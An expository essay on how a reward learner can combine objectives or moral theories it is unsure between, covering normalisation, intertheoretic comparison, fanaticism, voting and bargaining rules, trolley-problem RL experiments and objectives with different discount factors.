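For a reward learner, the designer would have to specify in advance a set of possible menus and their probabilities, compute one divisor for each objective, and keep the divisors fixed even when unforeseen options appear. Including every conceivable option doesn't work for range normalisation, because many theories have no best or worst conceivable outcome, so their range is infinite. A designer can estimate variance by sampling policies at random, but range is harder to estimate this way because the sample may miss the extremes. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors admit that an agent will often have little idea where an option lies among all possible options. They answer that they are describing which choice is correct and that a usable procedure is a separate question, but a designer needs such a procedure.

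A fixed scale can also give surprising results when the learner discovers how much is at stake. Suppose one objective is average well-being, with a range of 1. The other is total well-being, with a range of 1 in a small world and 1,000 in a large one, and the large world has a probability of 1 per cent. The expected range for total well-being is about 11, so the learner divides total well-being by 11. Its range is then only 0.09 in the small world, where it hardly affects the choice, and 91 in the large one, where average well-being hardly matters. Rescaling separately for each world would remove this swing, but it would also reduce the influence of total well-being in the worlds where most is at stake. Expected value should produce the swing if the scale reflects a real comparison between the objectives, but the swing is harder to accept if the scale was meant to give them equal influence.

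### Using what the objectives have in common

Tarsney thinks a scale should come from the content of the theories wherever possible. In his simplest case, Alice is unsure whether only pleasure has value or beauty does too. Both theories explain the value of pleasure in the same way, so a unit of pleasure should be worth the same under both. Range normalisation would almost always give it a different value under each theory.

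The same idea applies to a cleaning robot that can't clean a room without breaking a vase. Suppose R1 gives 10 points for a clean room, and R2 gives 10 points for a clean room and 30 for an intact vase. The robot has credence 0.6 in R1 and 0.4 in R2. If the cleaning points have the same value under both objectives, cleaning scores 10 and leaving the room alone scores 12. Range normalisation over these two options gives 0.6 to cleaning and 0.4 to leaving the room alone, so the robot breaks the vase. It treats R1's 10-point difference as equal to R2's 20-point difference, although a clean room is worth the same under both objectives.

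Tarsney extends the method with bridging theories. If pleasure is the only value in one theory and beauty is the only value in another, a third theory that includes both can set an exchange rate between them, provided that the agent gives the third theory some credence. Such a bridge is not always available, because some claims about value may contradict each other, or a theory that combines them may make the values incomparable or give one absolute priority. For theories that remain unconnected, Tarsney considers statistical scaling and rules that need no common scale.

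MacAskill has suggested that theories might share an absolute scale of value, much as objects have absolute masses. Tarsney replies that a shared kind of quantity does not fix a conversion rate. Suppose an ancient theory of mass assigns a coin 1 obol and a modern one assigns it 0.72 grams. If both theories assign the coin the same mass, an obol is 0.72 grams. But the ancient theory might assign an inflated balloon 1 obol where the modern one assigns it 2 grams. If both assign the balloon the same mass, an obol is 2 grams. We need to know which objects the theories assign the same mass before we can convert between them.

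This requirement makes the method harder to apply to trained reward models. The cleaning robot's objectives have explicit terms that a designer can match, but two neural networks that each output a single number do not. The designer would have to find a type of outcome on which there is good reason to think the networks agree.

One commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested money as the common reference point, so that an extra dollar has the same value under every theory. But if money is almost worthless under a theory, everything else in that theory would receive an enormous score. The commenter also noticed a feedback loop that ends with the agent spending nothing on a theory with diminishing returns. Spending less on the theory raises the value of its next dollar, so the rule scales the whole theory down, and the agent then spends even less on it.

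### Scales as judgements

Perhaps there is no scale to discover. In *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Riedener (2019) argues that comparisons between theories depend on the agents who are uncertain. They result from ideal deliberation, under certain epistemic norms, about what one ought to do given one's uncertainty. On this view, the comparison between R1 and R2 comes out of thinking carefully about what to choose, so we don't need to find it before we can choose.

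On a more permissive view, the scale expresses the agent's judgement about how much each theory would matter if it were true. A designer could ask people how large a gain on R2, if R2 is right, would justify losing a point on R1, if R1 is right. The answers would give the product of credence and unit, which is all a weighted sum needs, as the case of Raphael and his two patients showed. The drawback is that two designers with the same evidence could set different rates without either being mistaken. Riedener's norms are meant to rule out some of those rates.

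The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr proposes to avoid comparing theories by doing without them. According to *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022), an agent using her method divides its credence among hypotheses about narrower normative questions, such as whether the suffering of fish is as bad in itself as human suffering, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. The cleaning robot's designer would replace R1 and R2 with a single reward function containing an uncertain number, the value of the vase relative to a clean room.

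Aboodi argues that this does not remove the need to justify the comparisons, although he thinks the method can still work. To see why they need justifying, suppose the vase is equally likely to be worth four clean rooms or a quarter of one. If a clean room is worth 1 point on both hypotheses, the vase is worth 2.125 points on average and the robot should protect it. But if the vase is worth 1 point on both hypotheses, a clean room is worth 2.125 points on average and the robot should clean. The hypotheses are the same in both calculations, so someone still has to say which good keeps its value when the hypothesis changes.

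### When a tiny credence decides everything

On a common scale, extreme stakes can outweigh a tiny credence. Philosophers call this objection fanaticism, and it is the one already raised against MacAskill's proposal. Suppose we add R3 to the running example with a credence of 0.001, taken from R1, and R3 scores B at 10,000 and the other options at 0. The weighted sum of B rises from 3.2 to 13.2, while A has 5.99, so the learner chooses B because of an objective to which it gives almost no credence. Armstrong's post gives a more extreme example, a theory that multiplies average well-being by two to the power of the population. For ten thousand people, the multiplier has more than three thousand digits, so no ordinary credence would be small enough to offset it.

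If the stakes and the credence are both correct, maximising expected value requires following R3. However, these may be the learner's least reliable estimates. It has little basis for choosing a credence of one in a thousand over one in a million, and whether it follows R3 can depend on which it uses.

Normalisation limits the problem. If the learner scales by range within each decision, an objective with a credence of 0.001 can never change the gap between two options by more than 0.001. But options such as E then make planning unstable. Scaling by variance once, over all decisions, avoids that instability but gives weaker protection, because an objective's stakes can be concentrated in rare cases. An option with a prior probability of one in a million can lie about 1,000 standard deviations from the objective's mean. Even if the objective has a credence of only 0.001, that option then counts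 as much as one standard deviation on an objective that is certainly true. Both methods also discard any real differences in stakes, as with the vase.

Tarsney accepts some fanaticism. He considers an agent with a credence of 0.999 in a theory that bases morality on mutual agreement and 0.001 in Kantianism. A theory that combines the two would give Kantian duties absolute priority. He grants that it seems wrong for the less likely theory to decide every conflict, but thinks that some claims about value may carry more weight than others. He points out that credences close to zero raise the same difficulty as ordinary gambles that offer a tiny chance of a huge prize. He hopes that a general solution for those gambles, such as ignoring negligible probabilities or permitting risk aversion, will also work here.

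Ignoring small probabilities makes plans unstable again. Suppose the learner disregards any objective with a credence below 0.001, and R3 has a credence of 0.0006. A test will either raise this to 0.0012 or reduce it to zero, with equal chances. Before the test, the learner plans to ignore R3 whatever the result. If the result is positive, it follows R3, even though it knew that this result was possible. Which objectives fall below the threshold also depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses, since splitting one objective into many slight variants could push all of them below it.

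Risk aversion helps only when the unlikely objective assigns an enormous gain to some outcome. If it assigns an enormous loss, a risk-averse learner gives the objective even more weight. A designer could instead cap both the gains and the losses that any objective can assign. But the designer would have to choose the caps, and the learner would no longer distinguish one catastrophe from a thousand if both were beyond the cap on losses.

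## What are the alternatives to adding, and do they hold up over time?

A weighted sum needs a common scale, and even with one, an objective with a tiny credence can decide the result if its scores are extreme enough. Most alternatives are designed to avoid one of these problems. Some use only credences and rankings. Bargaining rules use scores but need no common unit, and medians keep the common scale but ignore extreme scores.

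| Rule | What the learner does | What it needs | Choice in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follows the objective with the highest credence | Credences | A |
| Borda count | Gives options points for their place in each ranking, weighted by credence | Rankings and credences | A |
| Nash bargaining | Maximises a product of the objectives' gains over a fallback | Scores, credences and a fallback | A with probability 0.2, otherwise C (fallback of zero) |
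| Highest median | Picks the option with the highest middle score | Comparable scores and credences | A |

### Following the likeliest objective

Philosophers use the name My Favourite Theory for the rule of following whichever moral theory one finds most credible. Many people do something like this when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and act accordingly. The rule never compares scores across theories, so the problem of scale does not arise.

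The usual objection is that the rule ignores the stakes. If R1 has a credence of 0.51, the rule follows R1 even when two options differ very little under R1 and by a large amount under R2. A defender can reply that calling the second difference "large" assumes a common scale, which the rule does not need.

A second objection is that the rule's choice depends on how we count theories. If we split R1 into two variants with credence 0.3 each, R2 becomes the favourite with 0.4, and the learner switches from A to B even though both variants of R1 favour A. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, suggested treating two theories as one if the agent is certain it will never face a choice on which they disagree. William MacAskill objected that someone almost sure that the worse off deserve priority, but unsure how much, would then have to follow utilitarianism, because each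 version of the priority view has less credence than utilitarianism does. Gustafsson answers that if those versions belong together, there must be a principled way to group theories, and the rule can use it. Grouping is a practical difficulty for neural reward models, because two separately trained networks will almost always disagree about something.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives up the rule for a different reason. Suppose the learner has equal credence in R1 and R2, and is about to receive evidence that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between a bold and a safe option.

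| Evidence favours | Option | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| R1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| R2 | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| R2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the learner takes the bold option in both cases. If R1 is true, the evidence favours it with probability 0.6, so the expected score on R1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, the expected score on R2 is also 3.4 if R2 is true. Always playing safe would score 4 either way. The learner therefore follows a plan it knows is worse whichever objective is true, and we can see this without comparing R1 with R2.

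Gustafsson gives another example in which the options do not depend on the evidence, since that dependence may seem odd. Whatever the evidence, the learner is equally likely to face a bold option scoring (7, 1) or one scoring (1, 7), and the safe alternative always scores (6, 6). With the same shift in credence, following the favourite objective gives 5.3 on the true objective on average, while always choosing the safe option gives 6.

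A resolute learner could apply the rule once, to whole plans, and stick to the plan it chose. It would avoid the worst plan, which is to be bold in both cases, because that plan isn't best under either objective. But it would have to ignore the evidence when it arrived, which defeats the purpose of learning.

Gustafsson argues that the problem affects any rule that avoids comparisons between theories. The only information such a rule can use in the first choice is that the theories disagree about the two options and that one theory is slightly more credible, so it is hard to see what the rule could do except follow that theory. If the rule also ignores options that are no longer available, it has to be bold in both cases.

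A fixed exchange rate between the objectives prevents this, even if the rate is arbitrary. Suppose the learner counts a point on R2 as worth ten points on R1 and maximises the weighted sum. It then plays safe if the evidence favours R1 and acts boldly if the evidence favours R2. Its expected scores are 2.8 if R1 is true and 4.6 if R2 is true, which is worse than the safe plan on one objective but better on the other. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected value may still be the best approach, even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary.

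### Voting with rankings

Some objectives may only rank options. An ethical theory built on rules might rank lying as worse than staying silent without specifying how much worse, which leaves no amounts to average. For such theories, MacAskill proposed a voting method called the Borda count. Ecoffet and Lehman report that he considers it a principled way to turn a ranking into numbers.

An option's Borda score on an objective is the number of options the objective ranks below it, minus the number it ranks above it. The learner multiplies each score by its credence in that objective, then adds the results for each option. R1 ranks A first, C second and B last, so A gets 2 points, C gets 0 and B gets −2. R2 ranks them in the reverse order. The totals are 0.4 for A, 0 for C and −0.4 for B.

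The count has an advantage over My Favourite Theory when the most likely objective is unusual. Suppose three objectives rank X, Y and Z as follows.

| Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | X | Y | Z |
| 0.3 | Y | Z | X |
| 0.3 | Z | Y | X |

My Favourite Theory picks X, although objectives with a combined credence of 0.6 rank it last. The Borda count gives −0.4 to X, 0.6 to Y and −0.2 to Z, so it picks Y, which no objective ranks last. The Borda count also always ranks the options on a fixed menu, whereas comparing them in pairs by credence can lead to a cycle.

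If the objectives do have meaningful scores, the Borda count discards most of that information, since a lead of 0.1 earns as many points as a lead of 10. Its result also depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add option D, which scores 3 on both objectives. C is better than D on both, so D should make no difference. But D comes third in both rankings, which pushes A further down R2's ranking. The totals are now 0.6 for A and 1 for C, so the learner now picks C.

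This makes plans unstable, as option E did under normalisation. If D is available only at first, the learner plans to take C but takes A once D is gone. The Borda count also fails Gustafsson's test, because with only two options it picks whichever one the side with more credence prefers. Ranking each option against every possible option, not just those on the menu, would keep the scores fixed. But Gustafsson points out that there seem to be infinitely many possible options, so most would have infinitely many ranked both above and below them, leaving their scores undefined.

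### A parliament of delegates

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea in more detail.

The hope is that delegates who care little about one issue will give way on it in return for support on another. Each theory would then prevail on the issues where it has most at stake, without anyone having to put the theories on a common scale. Whether this happens depends on the voting procedure. Under majority rule with 100 delegates, the 60 who represent R1 can pass anything they like, so they choose A and have no reason to bargain.

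Suppose instead that if the delegates can't agree, one of them is drawn at random to decide. The expected scores are then 6 on R1 and 3.2 on R2, as with Armstrong's randomly picked objective. Both sides now have a reason to make a deal, because any lottery that picks A with a probability between 0.2 and 0.36, and C otherwise, is better for both. At 0.3, for example, the expected scores are 6.5 and 3.5.

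The random draw has to remain only a threat, because using it to make real decisions would be dangerous. Ecoffet and Lehman consider an action that is disastrous under theories with 99.9 per cent of the credence but favoured by the remaining theory. An agent that draws a theory at random at every step will almost certainly take that action eventually.

Trades over time also need someone to enforce them. Suppose R2's delegates give way today in return for support next week, but before then new evidence cuts the learner's credence in R2 from 0.4 to 0.1. Next week's parliament has only ten delegates for R2, and the other ninety have nothing to gain by keeping the deal. If they refuse, R2's delegates should have foreseen the risk and demanded more today. If the learner enforces the deal, it gives R2 more influence than the evidence now supports. Either way, the parliament has to decide how much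 past credences should count.

### Bargaining for a product

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, set voting aside and treat the theories purely as parties to a bargain. They use a version of John Nash's bargaining solution in which credences measure bargaining power. For each option or lottery a, theory i has an expected score uᵢ(a) and a credence pᵢ. The learner also needs a disagreement point d, which specifies the score dᵢ that each theory would get without a deal. It considers only options that leave no theory below its disagreement score, and among these it maximises

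(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

Changing a theory's unit multiplies every product by the same number, and changing its zero shifts uᵢ and dᵢ equally, so neither affects the choice. The splitting that causes problems for My Favourite Theory doesn't affect this rule either. If R1 becomes two identical copies with credence 0.3 each, the product of their factors equals R1's original factor, which had exponent 0.6.

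However, it is unclear what "without a deal" means for theories in one agent's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points, including the worst score available to each theory, the result of picking a theory at random, and doing nothing. In the running example, the learner always ends up with some lottery over A and C, but the probabilities depend on the disagreement point.

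| Disagreement point | Scores without a deal | Probability of A (otherwise C) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst scores among A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0.20 |
| A random objective decides | (6, 3.2) | 0.30 |
| Worst scores when E (−5, 0) is also available | (−5, 0) | 0 |

In the last row, including option E changes the decision again, even though no sensible learner would take it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by computing the worst scores only over Pareto-optimal options, which exclude E.

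Even with a well-chosen disagreement point, the rule can fail Gustafsson's test. If the learner uses the worst scores in each choice, the disagreement point is (4, 1) when the evidence favours R1 and (1, 4) when it favours R2. The best bargain in both cases is to be bold with probability 0.6. The expected score on the true objective is then 3.64, which is less than the 4 the learner could have got by playing safe.

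### One decision or two?

The bargaining solution can also depend on how the learner groups its decisions. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory. The donation matters far more than the killing under utilitarianism, and far less under the common-sense theory. The table gives the utilitarian score first.

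| | Let two die | Kill one |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (9, 9) | (10, −10) |
| Help homeless people | (−10, 10) | (−9, −9) |

If Jenny bargains over both decisions together, she lets two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on each theory. If she bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each one. Her expected score on each theory is then zero, because the four combinations are equally likely. A weighted sum with fixed weights gives the same answer whether she decides jointly or separately, because each theory's total score is the sum of its scores for the two decisions.

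In the earlier example, the geometric rule lost on both objectives because it compromised separately on each menu, and Jenny's problem has the same cause. In principle she could treat her whole life as one decision, but nobody can compute that. Any practical learner has to divide up its decisions, and the bargaining solution doesn't determine where to divide them.

### A lottery the learner won't stop drawing

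With a disagreement point of zero, Nash bargaining is the geometric rule. Under this rule, randomising is better than choosing C outright in the first row of the disagreement table. A lottery that yields A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8 has expected scores of 6 and 4, so its value is 6^0.6 × 4^0.4 = 5.10, compared with 5 for C alone.

If the learner draws A, the product is zero, so it would rather have C. It would prefer a new draw even more, since the lottery is worth 5.10. It would also prefer a new draw if it drew C, which is worth only 5. A learner that reevaluates its options after every draw, and can always draw again, will never act. As in the coin tree, it can carry out its plan only by binding itself to the first result.

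Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace this preference for lotteries to the logarithms in the rule. The logarithms make the learner cautious about which theory is true but not about ordinary chance, because they apply to expected scores.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with James, who is unsure whether a donation does more good by fighting poverty or by improving animal welfare. If he maximises expected value and each cause has constant returns, he should give everything to one cause, unless the two are exactly tied. Many people would rather split the money. Under bargaining, with the worst scores as the disagreement point, James should split it in proportion to his credences, but tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner counts as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would accept the coin toss as just as good, so the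 case may support bargaining less than it first appears to. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected value, though they have since left the question open.

Later work starts from the intuition in favour of splitting. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores an internal bargain that gives each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources proportional to the agent's credence in that theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a new bargaining approach meant to respect this kind of proportionality, which they say philanthropists already use in some form to distribute billions of dollars. When a budget is split this way, a natural disagreement point is what each representative could achieve by spending its share alone. This helps less when a learner must choose a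 single policy, because it may have nothing to divide. If credences change, the learner also needs a rule for whether a representative keeps what it saved when its theory was more credible.

### Discarding the extremes

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, by contrast, assumes that the theories' scores are fully comparable, including their zero points, and tries to stop unlikely theories from dominating. One proposal is a trimmed mean. For each option, the learner sorts the scores, discards the lowest ones whose credences total at most a limit k, does the same with the highest, and averages the rest. The other is the median, the score with at most half the credence below it and at most half above.

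The paper's example is a robot that can reach only one of two rooms in a burning building. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that they are at home.

| | Utilitarian theory (credence 0.99) | Duty-based theory (credence 0.01) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

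The weighted sum sends the robot right because of a theory with a credence of 1 per cent. With k = 0.1, the trimmed mean discards that theory's scores and the robot goes left, as it does under the median. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* proves that no group of theories with a combined credence of up to k can dominate a trimmed mean, though larger groups can. The median is safe from any group with a combined credence below one half.

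But the median can ignore stakes altogether. Once a theory has more than half the credence, its score is the median for every option, so it alone determines the choice. In the running example, the learner would take A even if B scored a million on R2. The median therefore fails Gustafsson's test just as My Favourite Theory does. A learner using it takes the bold option in both cases, for an expected value of 3.4 instead of 4. A common scale does not help, because the median makes no use of it. A trimmed mean with k = 0.1 passes the test, because neither objective is unlikely enough to discard.

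A learner that uses the median can reverse its plan even when its credences stay fixed. Suppose it gives three objectives equal credence. A coin toss gives the learner Z on heads and a choice between X and Y on tails.

| | First objective | Second objective | Third objective | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Z on heads, X on tails | 0 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
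| Z on heads, Y on tails | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | **5** |

Before the toss, the learner plans to take Y on tails, because Y serves the first objective and Z may serve the second. But after tails, it prefers X. Trimmed means have another weakness: if evidence raises the credence in an extreme objective from just below k to just above it, that objective can go from having no influence to deciding everything.

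### What happened when researchers trained agents

Ecoffet and Lehman turned two of these ideas into reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. The agents divided their credence between a utilitarian theory, which counts everyone harmed, and a deontological one, which counts only harm the agent causes. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote each theory's scores by hand and used a single training run for each variant, so the results show how the algorithms behave but not how often the same problems would arise in a large system.

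Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a budget of votes to cast for or against actions during an episode. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. A separate neural network for each theory learns how to use its budget to maximise that theory's score. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing its strategy alone. Nash's bargaining solution is a different idea and gives different results.

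In the simplest world, the agent can divert the trolley from a group of people towards one bystander. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won, whether the group contained two people or ten. Each network had learned to cast all its votes for its preferred action, since there was no later decision to save them for. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and did not know the stakes of the second, the networks sometimes saved votes, and the stakes began to affect which theory won.

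A second world added a compromise.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that it hits X people | −X | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never diverted the trolley, although diverting it was close to the best result for both theories. The networks sometimes reached that compromise when they trained without knowing which theory they would face, which suggests that the failure came partly from tactical voting.

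The other method, variance voting, does not allow tactics. It normalises the variance of each theory's expected future scores across the states the agent visits, then takes the credence-weighted sum. Variance voting responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were close. It failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday action that scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never took this action, but the action changed the scale, as option E did, and here it reduced the utilitarian theory's influence. The agent then let the trolley hit the larger group in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

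One environment tested plans directly by having a guard protect the large man, so the agent had to lie to the guard before it could push the man. The lie is wrong under the deontological theory, so lying and then not pushing is worse than doing nothing on that theory, and no better on the utilitarian one. Yet agents trained with ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of actions, often lied and then didn't push. Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow at the next step, so the utilitarian estimate treated the lie as leading to the push. But when the agent could push, the deontological theory outvoted the utilitarian one. Ecoffet and Lehman corrected this by estimating each action's value from what the combined agent would actually do next, which is a form of sophisticated choice. The agents then rarely told the pointless lie, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute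 the remaining cases to unstable training.

Training can also fail to settle. Nash voting was often unstable, and when the agent faced the compromise problem twice in a row, it was unclear whether any stable solution existed. Variance voting settled in most of the experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case where it cannot. Two theories with equal credence disagree about whether to go left or right. If the agent goes left, the states it visits give the theory that favours right a slightly smaller variance, 1,252 against 1,300. That theory's votes then count for more, so the agent should go right. Going right reverses the variances, so the agent should go left again. A policy that goes each way half the time would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm that might find it.

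## What if the objectives discount the future differently or rest on different beliefs?

So far, a learner that added its objectives with fixed weights could carry out its plans because all the objectives were assumed to discount the future at the same rate and use the same probabilities. If the discount rates differ, the learner can break its own plans, and if the probabilities differ, it can miss agreements that every party would welcome.

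### Work and play

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, models procrastination as the equally weighted sum of the returns on two objectives, work and play. Each day an agent either works or plays. A day of play earns 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5, so playing tomorrow counts half as much as playing today. A day of work earns 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9.

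| Plan | Play objective | Work objective | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But if it adds the two returns again each day, counting from that day, it gets the same table every time and plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

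Suppose an agent is choosing whether to play or work tomorrow. Valued from tomorrow, playing gains 0.5 on one objective and loses 0.3 on the other, so the agent prefers playing by 0.2. Valued from today, the gain shrinks to 0.25 but the loss only to 0.27, so the agent prefers working by 0.02. It therefore plans to work, then changes its mind the next day. If the objectives had the same discount factor, the gain and the loss would shrink in the same proportion, and the agent would make the same choice on both days.

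Economists have long known that a single agent can have this problem. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts, Robert Strotz showed that an agent whose discount rate varies over time can abandon its earlier plan even without new information. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a way of discounting as temporally consistent if delaying two streams of rewards by the same number of steps never changes which is better. Only exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor for each step of delay, meets this definition.

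The sum of two objectives can fail this test even if each objective passes it. Suppose both reward the same thing and have equal weights, but their daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. In the sum, the first day of delay leaves 70 per cent of a reward's value. The second day leaves 76 per cent of what remained, the third 81 per cent, and later days close to 90 per cent. The sum therefore discounts early days of delay more steeply than later ones, although each objective discounts every day at the same rate.

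### Why the discount factors have to match

Pitis proves that no combination rule can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- VNM axioms: each objective and the combination satisfy them when ranking lotteries over starting states and policies.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers "take action a, then follow policy Π" to "take action a, then follow policy Ω" exactly when it would prefer Π to Ω after taking a. This also applies to each objective and to the combination.
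- Pareto indifference, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any objectives that satisfy the first two conditions, whatever their discount factors.
- Sensitivity: every objective can affect the combined ranking, so no weight is zero.

The proof also assumes at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. It starts from the fact that the first two conditions give every objective a familiar form:

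Vᵢ(a, then Π) = Rᵢ(a) + γᵢVᵢ(Π)

The value of a plan is the reward for its first action plus a discount factor times the value of the rest. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives a similar form from the VNM axioms plus the requirement that an agent can ignore the past when it compares futures. The combination also satisfies the first two conditions, so it has its own discount factor, γ*. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combination's value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with the same weights w₁ and w₂ in every state.

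Now suppose the agent will take action a and then follow either Π or another policy, Λ. Let D₁ and D₂ be Π's lead over Λ on each objective, measured after the action. The reward for a is the same in both plans and cancels out. There are two ways to calculate Π's combined lead as seen from before the action:

1. Discount each objective's lead, then add: w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
2. Add the leads, then discount the sum: γ*(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

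The two results must be equal for every policy. If Π ties with Λ on the first objective but not on the second, D₁ is zero and the equation becomes w₂γ₂D₂ = γ*w₂D₂. Since neither w₂ nor D₂ is zero, γ₂ = γ*. The same argument with a policy that ties only on the second objective gives γ₁ = γ*. The discount factors must therefore be equal, which contradicts unrestricted domain.

A designer can avoid the contradiction by combining only objectives with the same discount factor. According to Pitis, earlier reinforcement learning researchers assumed without justification that the tasks they merged shared one. If a household robot serves a couple, we have no reason to expect the two people to be equally patient.

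### Weights that depend on the past

The proof uses the same weights before and after the action. If the weights may depend on history, the contradiction disappears. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1:

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Gain from playing that day | Loss on work | Choice |
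|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Play |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 | Work |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 | Work |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.219 | Work |

The agent now plays once and works from then on, as it planned. On the second day it makes the same comparison as on the first, with the same numbers.

The combined reward no longer depends only on the current state and action, so it is not Markovian. A day of play adds 0.5 on the first day and 0.25 on the second, although nothing else has changed. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives a general reason for such cases. Every Markovian reward has an optimal policy that always acts the same way in the same state, but some combinations of objectives require a policy that changes over time. The same is true of standard risk-averse utility functions applied to the total return, so the cautious learner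 that maximises an expected square root would generally need memory too.

With two actions a day, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 days, but the agent needs to store only one number per objective, the factor by which its weight has changed. If the discount factors are constant, as they are here, the agent only needs to keep track of time. Only the ratio between the weights affects the agent's choices, so γ* can take any positive value. Pitis leaves the choice of γ* open as a normative question.

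Whether the learner should keep discounting from the first day depends on what the discount factors represent. With a single objective, the starting date makes no difference, because moving it later multiplies every value by the same number. With two objectives that discount differently, restarting each day changes their relative weights, much as rescaling the scores on every menu did. If exactly one objective is true, and its discount factor measures how much a reward on a given date matters, the learner has no reason to restart. But if the discount factors describe how impatient two people feel on any given day, their preferences tomorrow may be as good a basis for setting the starting date as their preferences today.

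### How much say should the first day have?

If the learner keeps the first day's weights, the first day's preferences govern all later days. Pitis cites a 1978 result by the economists John Ferejohn and Talbot Page. They showed that stationarity, a form of dynamic consistency introduced by Tjalling Koopmans, together with some mild axioms, makes the preferences of the first period decisive for all time. The most patient objective also gradually comes to dominate. After ten days, play has less than 0.3 per cent of the total weight. Something similar happens in the economic models that *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* describes. Krusell and Smith gave households different discount factors to reproduce the concentration of wealth, and in the long run the more patient households accumulated more assets.

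One response is to treat each day as a separate generation and give all of them a positive weight. But if there are infinitely many generations and their utilities are bounded, some finite number of early generations still decides the outcome. Economists have also shown that no rule can treat every generation equally and always respect strong Pareto. In the example, the best policy that acts the same way every day is to work for ever, which is worth 3.00 to each day's agent. Playing on the first day only would raise that day's value to 3.20 without harming any later day, but it would favour one generation. In 1996, Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise that lets both finite groups of early generations and the infinite future affect the outcome.

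Pitis proposes a compromise of a different kind, called historical discounting. Each tracked factor yᵢ starts at the objective's initial weight wᵢ. After each step, the agent updates it as before and then averages it with a fresh copy of the initial weight:

yᵢ ← η × yᵢγᵢ/γ* + (1 − η) × wᵢ

At η = 1 the agent always follows its first day's plan, and at η = 0 it starts over each day and never stops playing. If γ* is 0.9, an agent with η above 0.9 plays once and then works. At η = 0.8 it plays twice, although it planned to play once, and at η = 0.6 or below it plays forever.

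The case for historical discounting is stronger when preferences actually change. Pitis gives an example in which an objective that rewards play only after a long enough break gradually replaces the play objective over the first ten days.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first day's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
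| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

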